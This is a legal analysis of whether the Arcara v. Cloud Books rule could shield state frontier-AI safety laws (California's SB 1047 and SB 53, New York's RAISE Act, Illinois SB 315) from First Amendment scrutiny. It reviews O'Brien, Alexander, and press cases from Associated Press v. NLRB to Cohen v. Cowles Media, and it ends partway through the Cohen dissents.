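# Arcara v. Cloud Books and whether safety duties on AI developers can escape First Amendment review

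## First Amendment review and the AI duties at issue

The First Amendment bars Congress and the states from abridging the freedom of speech. Many laws, such as payroll taxes on newspapers and fire codes for bookstores, make speech harder or more expensive without raising a First Amendment question. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court applied this idea to an adult bookstore in New York State that officials wanted to close because of prostitution on the premises. Although closing the store would stop it from selling books there, the Court held that the First Amendment did not apply, because the law punished conduct that expressed nothing and covered any building, whatever business it housed.

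The rule now matters to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because three states have enacted safety laws for them since 2025. A developer that objects can argue that building and releasing a model is expression and that the safety duties burden that expression. A state can cite *Arcara* and answer that securing a file or installing an off switch communicates nothing, so the state needs no special justification for requiring it.

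### Three duties and four measures

This report tests that answer against three kinds of safety duty. A security duty requires a developer to protect a model from theft and tampering. The most important part to protect is the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A testing duty requires the developer to find out whether a model could help cause a disaster, such as a biological attack. A shutdown duty requires the developer to be able to stop a model's training or operation, or to actually stop it when some condition is met.

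The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required developers to have security and a shutdown capability in place before training a model, and to assess the model before releasing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, without giving a constitutional reason. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size instead of by the risks of their actual use, and he wanted a firmer empirical basis.

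A year later, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). New York passed its RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in 2025 and then rewrote it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its main duties start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

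Of the four measures, only SB 1047, which never became law, imposed a shutdown duty outright. The three enacted laws instead require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the protection of unreleased weights and the assessment of dangerous capabilities. None of the three laws lists shutdown as a required topic, though a developer could choose to include it, perhaps under its response to incidents.

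### The order of a court's questions

A court that hears a free-speech challenge to a law usually asks whether the First Amendment applies, then which level of scrutiny applies, and finally whether the law survives it. Scrutiny here means a court's demand that the government justify the law because it burdens speech. The Congressional Research Service, in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), reminds legislators that a law is not invalid merely because a court finds that it restricts speech.

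*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court ruling on state social-media laws, contrasts two older cases that show how the opening question works. Florida once required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticized. The Court struck down that law in 1974 because it interfered with editors' choices about what to print. California required a shopping mall to let members of the public hand out leaflets there, and the Court rejected the mall owner's challenge in 1980. Both laws forced a private business to make room for other people's words, but the newspaper was engaged in expression and the mall owner did not claim to be.

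If the First Amendment applies, the level of scrutiny depends mostly on whether the law regulates speech based on its content. A content-based law normally gets strict scrutiny, which requires that the law be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A content-neutral law normally gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires that the law serve an important government interest without burdening speech substantially more than necessary. The Congressional Research Service notes, however, that in some cases the Supreme Court has declared an intrusion on editorial choice invalid without naming a level of scrutiny.

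The last question is whether the government's reasons are strong enough and whether the law fits them. In *Moody*, Texas had barred large platforms from removing posts because of the viewpoint they expressed. The Supreme Court did not need to choose between the two levels of scrutiny for the platforms' main feeds, because Texas wanted to correct the balance of opinion there and a state may not pursue that aim by overriding private speakers. The Court upheld federal rules that made cable operators carry local stations, even though the rules interfered with the operators' editorial choices, because it found them necessary to preserve local broadcasting.

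### The O'Brien test

The Court has a separate test for conduct that also expresses a message. In March 1966, David Paul O'Brien, an opponent of the Vietnam War, burned his draft card in front of a hostile crowd outside a courthouse in South Boston. Draft cards showed that a man had registered for military service, and Congress had made destroying them a crime in 1965. O'Brien told federal agents that he knew this was a crime and had burned his card anyway because he was a pacifist. A trial court convicted him. An appeals court then held the 1965 law unconstitutional on the ground that it singled out protesters.

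The Supreme Court reinstated the conviction. It refused to accept that conduct becomes speech whenever a person means to express an idea by it. It then assumed, for the sake of argument, that burning the card carried enough of a message to bring in the First Amendment, and asked whether the government had justified the law. Under the Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a regulation of such conduct stands if it meets four conditions:

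1. The regulation lies within the government's constitutional power. Congress may raise armies, and so it may register people for service and issue cards to them.
2. It furthers an important or substantial interest. The cards proved registration, carried the details a man needed to deal with his local draft board, and reminded him to report a change of address. Banning their destruction also made forgery easier to trace.
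3. That interest is unrelated to suppressing expression. The government wanted the cards intact so that the draft would run smoothly, and burning one frustrated that aim whatever message the burning conveyed.
4. The incidental restriction on speech is no greater than is essential to the interest. The Court could think of no narrower way to keep the cards available than a ban on willfully destroying them, and the law did nothing more.

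The third condition concerns the interest a law serves, not the motives of the legislators who passed it. O'Brien had argued that Congress passed the 1965 law to stifle dissent, but the Supreme Court held that it could not strike down an otherwise valid statute because of Congress's purpose. Later decisions loosened the fourth condition, so "essential" now means roughly that the law may not burden substantially more speech than necessary. This makes the O'Brien test nearly the same as intermediate scrutiny.

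### What a finding of "no scrutiny" changes

O'Brien lost, but only after the government had explained what the draft cards were for and why it needed to punish their destruction. If a court decides that a law regulates only nonexpressive conduct, meaning conduct that does not itself communicate, it does not require that kind of explanation. Calling this "no scrutiny" is slightly inaccurate, because every law must still pass rational-basis review, the weakest test in constitutional law, which requires only a reasonable relation to a legitimate aim. The state does not have to prove tailoring or assemble evidence. A plausible guess by legislators about the danger is enough, and the challenger must show that the guess was irrational.

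To defend a duty to protect model weights from theft under intermediate scrutiny, California would have to show that stolen weights pose a real danger and that its security rules do not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Under rational-basis review, the duty would survive if a reasonable legislator could think a stolen model might help an attacker.

The standard of review matters for these laws because critics dispute their factual basis. Newsom's veto message described SB 1047 as "a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Had the bill become law and faced heightened scrutiny, a challenger would have used that criticism against it. Under rational-basis review, the criticism would hardly matter. The findings in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) are cautious. They express a "concern" that advanced systems "could" have catastrophic capabilities,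 and they cite legislative testimony and an expert report. That is ample support under rational-basis review. It might also be enough under intermediate scrutiny, where courts give legislatures some room to predict, but a state should expect challengers to contest the evidence.

States therefore have an incentive to argue that no speech is involved. That argument initially succeeded in *Moody*, when the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard the Texas case, held that the platforms' moderation was "not speech" and lifted the order blocking the law. The Supreme Court later called this a serious misunderstanding of its precedents, at least for Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

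Even if an AI law escaped First Amendment review under Arcara, it could still be challenged on other grounds. Before Pritzker signed SB 315, the law firm Akerman said the bill might be challenged for being too vague and for burdening interstate commerce, though it thought both claims would struggle.

### Facial and as-applied challenges

A developer can challenge a law as applied to its own conduct or on its face. A successful as-applied challenge protects the challenger on the facts of its case, while a successful facial challenge can end the law's enforcement against everyone. Outside the First Amendment, a facial challenger must usually show that the law would not be valid under any circumstances, or that it lacks a plainly legitimate sweep. In speech cases, the standard is lower but still high. The challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared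 with its legitimate ones.

In *Moody*, the Supreme Court required courts to make that comparison thoroughly. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, had brought facial challenges to Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms moderate posts. The litigation focused on the main feeds of the biggest services, and the Supreme Court vacated both appeals courts' rulings because neither court had looked further. A court must first work out everything the law covers, which in this case meant asking whether these laws reached direct messages, Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy, or payments between friends on Venmo. It must then decide which of those applications violate the First Amendment and weigh them against the rest.

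The conduct argument can therefore help a state defend an AI law even when it succeeds only in part. Suppose a court finds that a statute burdens speech when it governs the release of a model but not when it governs the locks on a server room. The server-room applications count in the state's favor, and enough of them could save the statute from a facial challenge.

Challengers can get around this by attacking one provision at a time. In *Moody*, the Court told the lower courts to analyze the limits on moderation separately from the duty to explain each removal to the user. SB 53 has a severability clause, so the rest of the act survives if a court strikes down one part. A developer that defeats a publishing requirement may therefore still be bound by its security obligations.

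### Duties to act and duties to publish or report

All four measures combine duties to act with duties to document and disclose. SB 1047 kept the two fairly distinct. It directly required developers to secure and assess the model and to build the shutdown capability. It separately required them to publish a redacted safety protocol, send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance every year, and report safety incidents.

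The enacted laws focus much more on disclosure. Developers must publish their frameworks, issue a transparency report when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Large developers must also send state officials summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

The *Arcara* argument fits the first group much better than it fits disclosure duties. A law that requires a company to publish a risk assessment requires it to produce words, so the state can hardly claim to regulate only nonexpressive conduct. This is compelled speech, and courts have separate rules for it. They often apply only lenient review when a business must disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, but may apply strict scrutiny when it must take a position on a contested question. Akerman considered the disclosure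 duties in SB 315 the most likely subject of a First Amendment dispute. It also thought they had a good chance of surviving, because they require a company to report what protocols it has adopted and what incidents have occurred, not to give its opinions.

Some provisions fall in between. Illinois requires an annual independent audit, which means opening the company's files to an outside auditor and publishing a summary of the findings. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* prohibits a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, so failing to file it can make developing or operating the model unlawful.

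The duty to comply with one's own framework is central to all three enacted laws and is the hardest provision to classify. In California, a developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and in New York and Illinois the maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. If a framework promises to keep the weights on isolated servers and the company moves them somewhere less secure, the state penalizes the move, which looks like conduct. But the promise exists only because the state required the company to write and publish it. A developer would argue that the whole scheme begins with compelled speech, and the state would reply that it is enforcing a security practice the company chose.

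## Arcara v. Cloud Books: the rule and its two exceptions

### The bookstore and the nuisance law

Cloud Books ran the Village Book and News Store in Kenmore, New York. The store sold sexually explicit books and magazines and showed sexually explicit films. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, a narrow category of sexual material, but no one argued that the store's material was obscene, so the courts treated it as protected speech.

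An undercover deputy sheriff reported seeing sexual acts and solicitation of prostitution at the store on several occasions. New York's public health law treated any place used for "lewdness, assignation, or prostitution" as a nuisance and required a court that found such a nuisance to close the premises for one year. Richard Arcara, the district attorney of Erie County, filed a civil suit to close the store.

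According to the New York Court of Appeals' later opinion in the same case, *People ex rel. Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986), the owner knew what customers were doing and had not stopped them, but nobody claimed that the owner had committed a crime. Arcara had not prosecuted the customers or asked for an injunction against sexual acts in the store. Instead, he sought a closure order that would have barred anyone from using the building for any purpose. Cloud Books could have continued its business next door if it found space there.

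The store asked the trial court to reject the closure claim before trial. According to the district attorney's lawyer at oral argument in the Supreme Court, the store argued that closure would be a prior restraint, an official order that forbids speech before it takes place. The trial court and an intermediate appeals court disagreed. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, accepted that the nuisance law covered bookstores but sided with the store on the First Amendment. It applied the O'Brien test and found that closure failed the fourth condition, because an injunction against the sexual acts alone would have dealt with the problem.

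### The reversal and the rule

The Supreme Court reversed 6–3 on July 7, 1986. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority, held that the New York court should not have used the *O'Brien* test at all. In *O'Brien*, the government had punished an act that was itself expressive. Burger wrote that the sexual activity in the Kenmore store "manifests absolutely no element of protected expression," a passage quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc. (1986)*.

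The choice of test decided the case. The store won in the state court, which applied the O'Brien test, and lost in the Supreme Court, which did not. Coenen (2018), a law professor who surveyed free-speech challenges to general laws, points out that the Supreme Court never questioned the state court's finding that closing the store would fail intermediate scrutiny.

Burger named two situations in which a penalty with only an incidental effect on speech still receives First Amendment scrutiny:

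1. The act that led to the penalty was expressive. In Burger's words, it was "conduct with a significant expressive element that drew the legal remedy". O'Brien's protest is the example.
2. The act was not expressive, but the law "has the inevitable effect of singling out those engaged in expressive activity". Burger's example was *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the Court struck down a Minnesota tax on large quantities of newsprint and ink. Buying ink communicates nothing, but the tax fell almost entirely on newspapers.

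Neither description fit the bookstore, and that ended the First Amendment inquiry.

Under this rule, a court considers the penalized conduct and whom the law covers, not how much speech the penalty will prevent. A frontier developer therefore cannot obtain First Amendment scrutiny just by showing that a fine or an order would delay its next model. It must show that the penalized conduct is expressive, or that the law inevitably singles out people engaged in expression.

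Coenen calls the burden in *Arcara* "doubly incidental" because neither the government's goal nor the punished act was related to speech. Bookselling suffered only because it took place in the same building. In *O'Brien*, only the government's goal was unrelated to speech. Campbell's *Speech Facilitating Conduct* (2016) draws a similar line with an "anti-targeting" principle, under which a special tax on newspapers raises a First Amendment question but a child labor law that also covers newspapers does not.

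The rule's limits are not entirely clear. Burger worded the second exception in three ways, which Coenen criticizes as needlessly confusing: a "disproportionate burden" on speakers, a burden that falls "almost exclusively" on them, and the "inevitable effect" of singling them out. A law that places 60 percent of its burden on speakers might burden them disproportionately but not almost exclusively. There may also be other exceptions, because Burger left intact *United States v. Albertini* (1985), which had applied the O'Brien test to a protester's illegal entry onto a military base.

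### Why the majority feared reviewing every remedy

Burger's main concern was that the store's argument would extend First Amendment review to ordinary theft and contract cases, where the state would have to justify its choice of penalty. "[E]very civil and criminal remedy", he wrote, "imposes some conceivable burden on First Amendment protected activities". A thief in prison cannot speak in public places, and a person who owes damages has less money to publish political messages.

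Srinivasan, in *Incidental restrictions of speech and the First Amendment*, extends the point to a parking ticket on a newspaper delivery van. But he is not sure that the fear of overload fully explains the Court's position, since judges could dispose of trivial claims with a quick balancing of interests. He suggests that the justices may also have worried about trivializing First Amendment protection, or about making the government defend every general law as the least restrictive means available. The last explanation seems the most convincing, because even a quick review would shift the burden of justification to the government whenever someone could point to lost speech.

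Burger's examples all involved people who had broken the law or owed damages. In 2006, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court considered whether the rule also covers people who have done nothing wrong. A Pittsburgh agency had used eminent domain, the government's power to take property for public use, to acquire 47 parcels in a run-down neighborhood, including the site of an adult business. The majority applied *Arcara* and did not subject the taking to First Amendment scrutiny. Two dissenters thought *Arcara* supported scrutiny because the business was legal. As Coenen notes, one could reply that every general law makes something unlawful that was lawful before. AI safety duties also regulate a lawful business, so a state defending them needs the Pennsylvania majority's reading of *Arcara*.

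Burger also observed that Cloud Books could sell the same books elsewhere, but this was a secondary point, made in a footnote answering the prior-restraint claim. He reasoned that closure would not keep any particular book from the public, because the company could reopen at another location, "even if such locations are difficult to find". Nor would closure depend on an official's decision that certain material was forbidden. Chief Justice William Rehnquist later quoted the footnote in *Alexander v. United States* (1993). Neither exception depends on whether another location exists, so a store that could not relocate would probably have lost as well.

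### O'Connor's warning about pretext

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor joined the majority and added a one-paragraph concurrence, which Justice John Paul Stevens joined. She thought it would be "absurd" to require First Amendment analysis whenever the government does something that might conceivably inhibit speech, such as arresting a newscaster for a traffic violation.

She added that courts would have to apply First Amendment review if a city used a nuisance law as a "pretext" for shutting a bookstore when it really objected to the store's indecent books or to the effects it expected such a store to have on the neighborhood. She saw no sign of pretext in the Kenmore case. Coenen reads the majority opinion as accepting this limit too.

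An Ohio appeals court applied it in *State ex rel. Konstam v. Video Visions* (1994), whose facts closely resembled *Arcara*'s. Officials wanted to close an adult bookstore because customers were masturbating in its video booths, under an ordinance covering any business where such acts occurred. But the owners had what the court called "overwhelming evidence" that the investigation was a pretext. The town had repeatedly failed to win obscenity convictions against them. Its council had then brought in experts on "dealing with pornography problems" and told local authorities to fight hard-core material, and the nuisance investigation began immediately afterward. The court concluded that *Arcara* supported the owners' First Amendment claim.

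That case concerned the motives of officials who enforced an existing law. The law is less settled when the improper motive belongs to the legislators who passed it. Suppose a council adopts a general ban on lewdness because its members want to close one bookstore, and an officer who does not care what the store sells later enforces the ban there. *O'Brien* suggests that the owner cannot rely on the council's motive. Yet the Supreme Court has since indicated that a law with a content-based purpose and justification receives strict scrutiny, and it has struck down laws for improper purpose under other parts of the Constitution, including the Equal Protection Clause. Coenen acknowledges that a large legislature's shared purpose is hard to establish, but he expects courts to hesitate before applying *Arcara* when overwhelming evidence shows that lawmakers meant to suppress protected speech.

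### Blackmun's dissent and the majority's answer

Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, argued that a court should not look only at what the state had punished. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", he argued, including laws not specifically directed at expression. When a state "directly and substantially impairs" First Amendment activity, such as by shutting a bookstore, it should at least have to show that it chose the least restrictive means. New York had not shown that milder measures would fail.

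Blackmun also feared that officials would use the decision as a "loophole". Until then, a state that wanted to ban a book had to prove, through special procedures, that it was obscene. Now a county could stop all book sales at a store for a year without proving anything about the books, as long as certain conduct had occurred on the premises. He warned that this conduct might be as innocent as repeated meetings between a man and a woman.

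His standard might not have covered O'Connor's newscaster, since a traffic arrest hardly impairs speech "substantially". The two sides mainly disagreed about whether judges should sort cases by the size of the burden on speech or by the kind of conduct the state punished. Sorting by conduct is more predictable and spares the state from defending most of its laws, but it can leave a heavy loss of speech unreviewed.

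The majority answered that selling books in a building does not protect illegal uses of it. Burger wrote that an exemption for booksellers could become a "cloak for obviously unlawful public sexual conduct". Coenen suggests that the majority may have included the exception for laws that single out speakers partly in response to Blackmun's alarm. If so, the response was incomplete, because the exception does not cover a county that enforces a truly general law only against bookstores it dislikes. The owner would still have to prove pretext.

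### The store wins under the New York Constitution

The case then went back to the New York Court of Appeals, which ruled for the store again on December 18, 1986, this time under the state constitution. The Supreme Court has the final word on the First Amendment, but a state may protect speech more strongly under its own constitution. Chief Judge Sol Wachtler, writing for a unanimous court, relied on New York's "long history and tradition of fostering freedom of expression".

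Wachtler reversed the federal rule's focus, considering the effect on protected activity rather than the nature of the conduct that had led the state to act. The test, he wrote, "is not who is aimed at but who is hit". A one-year closure plainly hit a bookseller, so the state had to prove that closure was no broader than necessary.

Wachtler also saw a tension in the district attorney's argument that closing the building would effectively disrupt the customers' illegal acts without unduly disrupting bookselling. He thought closure would disrupt both to about the same degree, whether much or little.

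Bookstores were still subject to general laws under the New York Court of Appeals' ruling, and the state could have closed the store if it had tried arrests or an injunction and failed. The judges also agreed with O'Connor that arresting a reporter for a traffic violation raises no constitutional issue, but on the different ground that the arrest's effect on speech is too slight and indirect. O'Connor's example therefore fits a test based on effects as well as it fits *Arcara*, so it is a weaker argument for ignoring effects altogether.

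According to *Press Wins Big Victory* (Goodale, 1987), few state courts, if any, were reading their own constitutions this way. In the same term, the New York court had used the state constitution to restore another of its rulings that the Supreme Court had reversed, in a case about search warrants for allegedly obscene films. The bookstore ruling still matters for New York's RAISE Act because a developer could challenge that law under the state constitution as well as the First Amendment.

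### Alexander v. United States

Seven years after *Arcara*, the Supreme Court applied the rule to a man whose crimes did involve expression. Ferris Alexander owned more than a dozen stores and theaters in Minnesota that dealt in sexually explicit material. A jury convicted him of 17 obscenity offenses and three offenses under RICO, the federal racketeering law. The convictions rested on four magazines and three videotapes. The trial court sentenced him to six years in prison, fined him $100,000, and ordered him to forfeit almost $9 million and his wholesale and retail businesses with all their assets, including books and films that no court had found obscene.

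Alexander argued that his case fell within *Arcara*'s first exception because selling obscene material, unlike prostitution, has an expressive element. He did not ask the justices to overrule *Arcara*, and he even conceded that the government could take a media business that a drug cartel had bought.

The Court rejected this by five votes to four. Rehnquist accepted that Alexander's conduct might be "expressive" but replied that the government may ban obscenity without violating the First Amendment. After *Alexander*, expressive conduct does not trigger the first exception if the expression is unprotected. The Illinois Supreme Court had taken the opposite view in 1989, when it refused to let a state close a bookstore for a year over a few obscene publications. It warned that the same logic would let a state shut down a newspaper over a few libelous passages. Coenen concludes that *Alexander*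 rejected the Illinois court's principle.

*Alexander* also allowed a harsher penalty than *Arcara*. Cloud Books faced a temporary closure and would have kept its stock, while Alexander permanently lost his businesses and their inventory. Rehnquist again noted the freedom to start over, since Alexander could return to the trade the next day with money untainted by his crimes. The forfeiture was not a prior restraint, because RICO allowed the government to take assets linked to racketeering whether they were books, sports cars, narcotics or cash. The Court sent the case back for a decision on whether the forfeiture was excessive under the Eighth Amendment, which limits fines and punishments. Rehnquist wrote that arguments about proportionality belonged under that amendment and should not influence the First Amendment analysis.

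Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote the main dissent. Stevens, who had been in the *Arcara* majority, joined it. Kennedy objected that the government was destroying lawful books and films because of what their owner had previously sold. He also saw a risk of the censorship O'Connor had warned about. In 1986, a federal commission on pornography had recommended using RICO and similar state laws to "substantially handicap" or "eliminate" pornography businesses.

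Kennedy thought *Arcara* depended on the difference between punishing a speech offense and punishing some other crime. He wrote that if the government takes a bookstore because its owner dealt in drugs, there is little reason to suspect the government of disliking the books, unless there is evidence of selective prosecution. Blackmun, who had dissented in *Arcara*, joined that part of Kennedy's opinion.

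## General laws applied to the press, from Associated Press v. NLRB to Cohen v. Cowles Media

The Supreme Court was requiring publishers to obey ordinary law half a century before *Arcara*. The publishers objected to rules about whom they could dismiss, what they had to pay their staff and how they shared news with competitors. A frontier developer's objection to safety duties would be similar, since the state would be telling it how to run a business whose product may be speech.

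### The editor whom the Associated Press dismissed

The Associated Press (AP) is a cooperative through which newspapers share news. Morris Watson worked in its New York office, where he judged the news value of incoming reports and rewrote them for transmission. In 1933 he helped organize AP's staff for the American Newspaper Guild, a union. AP executives objected several times and offered him inducements to stop. AP fired him in October 1935 and recorded the quality of his work as the reason.

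Three months earlier, Congress had passed the National Labor Relations Act, which protects employees' right to organize and forbids employers to fire them for organizing. The Guild complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the act. AP's lawyers raised constitutional objections, lost most of them and withdrew from the hearing. The Board found that AP had dismissed Watson for his union work. It ordered AP to offer him his job back, make up his lost pay and post notices promising to stop such dismissals. AP refused to comply, but in court it did not dispute the Board's finding about why it had dismissed him.

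The Associated Press argued that the NLRB's order violated the freedom of the press. Its member newspapers held every kind of political view and relied on it for unbiased reports. It said it could guarantee such reports only if it was completely free to dismiss the people who edited them.

The Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four in *Associated Press v. National Labor Relations Board* (1937). Justice Owen Roberts wrote that a newspaper publisher has "no special immunity from the application of general laws". He pointed out that AP had never accused Watson of slanting the news. Under the act, AP could still fire him for bias, incompetence or any other reason except union activity, and the order did not affect what AP published or how it edited its copy.

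Justice George Sutherland, writing for the four dissenters, thought that any legal limit on a publisher's power to dismiss editorial staff abridged the freedom of the press. Much of AP's news concerned conflicts between employers and unions, and a committed union man might slant it in ways AP couldn't prove. Sutherland compared him to a juror with a small stake in the verdict, whom a court excludes without waiting to see whether the stake affects his vote. If AP had to keep Watson, it would have to keep every Guild member on the editorial staff, and the union could gain considerable control over the news. Sutherland also thought that if a union dismissed the editors of its own journal for siding with employers, the government could not make the union take them back.

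Roberts declined to say what would happen if a publisher honestly believed that an employee's union ties would distort the news, because AP had not claimed to believe this about Watson. So the decision is narrower than its most famous sentence. The Court relied both on the labor law being general and on AP keeping control of its copy. A developer could use the second point against a safety duty that changed what its model tells users, but it would help less against a duty to lock a server room.

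The First Amendment can still limit a general law, even though the press has "no special immunity" from such laws. Roberts's examples of laws that publishers must obey included libel law, which punishes people for what they say. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court placed strict First Amendment limits on libel suits by public officials. The 1937 case established that the press has the same protection from general laws as everyone else, but it did not settle how much protection that is.

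### Antitrust law and the sharing of news

AP was back before the Supreme Court eight years later over its by-laws, which barred its more than 1,200 member newspapers from selling news to non-members and let a member obstruct a local competitor's application to join. If the member objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the membership and had to pay AP 10 percent of what AP had collected since 1900 from existing members in the same city and market. For a new morning newspaper in New York, this was more than $1.4 million.

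The federal government sued AP under the Sherman Act, the antitrust law that forbids businesses from combining to restrain trade. A lower court ordered AP to stop letting members block their competitors, and the Supreme Court upheld the order 5–3 in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). Justice Hugo Black saw no reason to treat publishers differently from businesses that sell food or steel. He also thought the First Amendment favored the government, because the public needs news from many competing sources. "Freedom to publish means freedom for all and not for some," he wrote. The order stopped publishers from agreeing to keep news from their rivals after deciding to publish it, but it did not force any newspaper to print anything or to release news it wanted to keep to itself.

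According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Collaboration and Competition in Information and News During Antitrust's Formative Era*, two ideas of press freedom were at issue in this case, one concerned with the rights of dominant newspapers and the other with those of readers and smaller papers. Roberts now sided with the dominant newspapers, arguing in dissent that the 1937 order had left AP in control of its news, whereas the new one dictated the terms on which AP must share its work. Justice Frank Murphy agreed that the press was subject to antitrust law, but he wanted clearer proof of a violation because he thought that government action aimed at how news is collected or distributed interferes with the press.

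Associated Press v. United States is more useful than Associated Press v. NLRB to a state defending an AI law. The Court applied a general law to by-laws that governed who could receive AP's news, which is closer to publishing than firing an editor is. But Justice Black did consider the First Amendment. He argued that enforcing the Sherman Act served the amendment's purposes, and a state could not easily say the same about a rule that delays the release of an AI model.

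### Wages and the exemption for small newspapers

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set minimum wages and required extra pay for overtime. The official who enforced it subpoenaed records from several newspaper publishers to learn whether the act covered them and whether they were complying. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the publishers argued to the Supreme Court that the First Amendment barred applying the act to newspapers at all. Justice Wiley Rutledge called this a "primary misconception", and the Court upheld the subpoenas.

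The publishers' better argument was that the wage law discriminated among newspapers by circulation, like the Louisiana tax the Court had struck down ten years earlier in *Grosjean v. American Press* (1936). Congress had exempted weekly and semiweekly newspapers that sold fewer than 3,000 copies, mostly in their home county.

According to Vile's (2009) summary of *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), Rutledge replied that Louisiana had imposed a special tax on newspapers, while Congress was treating small newspapers like other businesses of their size. The Court gave more detail in a companion case, *Mabee v. White Plains Publishing Co.*, about a New York daily that printed roughly 10,000 copies and sent about 45 of them out of state. It traced the exemption to a Kentucky congressman, who had complained that the act would cover a small-town printshop but not the butcher and the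 baker on either side of it. Congress had wanted to remove that disadvantage, and the Court saw no scheme to penalize the bigger papers.

A law can therefore distinguish between publishers and still count as general, at least if it also covers other businesses and has an economic reason for the distinction. The exemption eased the wage law's burden on some newspapers but did not make it a law about newspapers, in large part because it covered so much of American industry. The Court has been far less tolerant of size distinctions in laws that apply only to the press, such as the ink tax in *Minneapolis Star*.

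### Reporters before the grand jury

Paul Branzburg, a Kentucky newspaper reporter, wrote about watching two people make hashish from marijuana. He had promised not to identify them. A grand jury, which decides whether to bring criminal charges, summoned him to testify. According to the Supreme Court, he appeared but refused to name the two people. He argued that sources would stop talking to reporters who could be forced to expose them.

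In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a reporter has the same duty as any other citizen to answer a grand jury's relevant questions, even after promising a source confidentiality. This duty applies to everyone who may know something about a crime, and it does not restrict what a newspaper may print or require it to print anything.

According to Teaching American History's *Branzburg v. Hayes*, Justice Byron White's majority opinion judged the burden on news gathering to be "incidental" and "uncertain" and held that the grand jury's constitutional role outweighed it. White did this balancing once for all reporters instead of case by case. Justice Lewis Powell, one of the five justices in the majority, wrote separately to favor weighing the interests in individual cases, and many lower courts later relied on his opinion to give reporters a limited right to protect their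 sources. Because White justified applying a general duty to the press, *Branzburg* is an awkward precedent for the claim that general laws need no First Amendment justification.

### The broken promise to Dan Cohen

The Court made that claim most plainly in a case about reporters who had voluntarily exposed a source. In the last days of Minnesota's 1982 election for governor, Dan Cohen, who was working with the Republican campaign, offered documents to reporters from the *St. Paul Pioneer Press Dispatch* and the *Minneapolis Star and Tribune* if they would keep his identity confidential. They promised to do so, and he gave them public court records about Marlene Johnson, the Democratic-Farmer-Labor candidate for lieutenant governor.

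The records were less damaging than they first looked. Authorities had brought three charges of unlawful assembly against Johnson in 1969 over a protest about the hiring of minority workers, but eventually dropped them. In 1970 a court convicted her of petty theft for leaving a store without paying for $6 worth of sewing materials, apparently while in emotional distress, but a court later vacated the conviction. The editorial staffs of the two papers separately decided that Cohen's role was part of the story. Both papers named him, and his employer fired him the same day.

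Cohen sued the publishers for fraud and breach of contract. A jury awarded him $200,000 in compensatory damages and $500,000 in punitive damages. An appeals court threw out the punitive damages because he had not proved fraud, but it upheld the $200,000. The Minnesota Supreme Court reversed that award as well. It decided that contract law did not suit a promise between a reporter and a source, and it turned instead to promissory estoppel. That doctrine lets a court enforce a promise without a contract when someone has relied on it and only enforcement can prevent injustice. Neither side had argued this theory, which first came up when a judge asked about a related doctrine at oral argument. The court concluded that it had to balance the promise against the freedom of the press, and that enforcing the promise would violate the First Amendment.

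In *Cohen v. Cowles Media Co.* (1991), the Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. White, again writing for the majority, first found that the First Amendment could apply to a private lawsuit, because a state court would use official power to enforce a rule of state law. He then had to choose between two lines of precedent.

The newspapers relied on *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979), under which a state may not punish a newspaper for publishing lawfully obtained, truthful information about a matter of public importance unless it has an interest "of the highest order". White agreed with that rule but thought the cases about general laws controlled. Under those cases, reporters may not break into an office to find news, and they must answer grand juries, respect copyright, and follow labor, antitrust and tax law. Promissory estoppel applied to everyone in Minnesota and did not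 single out the press, so a court could enforce it against a newspaper under the same standard as against anyone else. If the ruling made newspapers less willing to reveal newsworthy sources, White considered that effect "incidental, and constitutionally insignificant".

White also denied that the award punished the newspapers for publishing the truth. He wrote that compensation is not a criminal penalty and that, constitutionally, it was no different from a generous bonus paid to a source. He doubted that the papers had obtained Cohen's name lawfully, at least for the purpose of publishing it, since they had learned it by making a promise they did not keep. Because Cohen sought compensation for losing his job and earning power, not for harm to his reputation or feelings, White did not consider the suit a libel case under another name.

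### The two dissents

Justice Harry Blackmun had joined the majority in *Branzburg*, but he thought White read the case too broadly. No one in *Branzburg* faced liability for what a newspaper had printed, whereas the alleged wrong in *Cohen* was the publication of true political information. Blackmun also thought it irrelevant that the press has no special immunity, because anyone who published Cohen's name would have had the same First Amendment defense.

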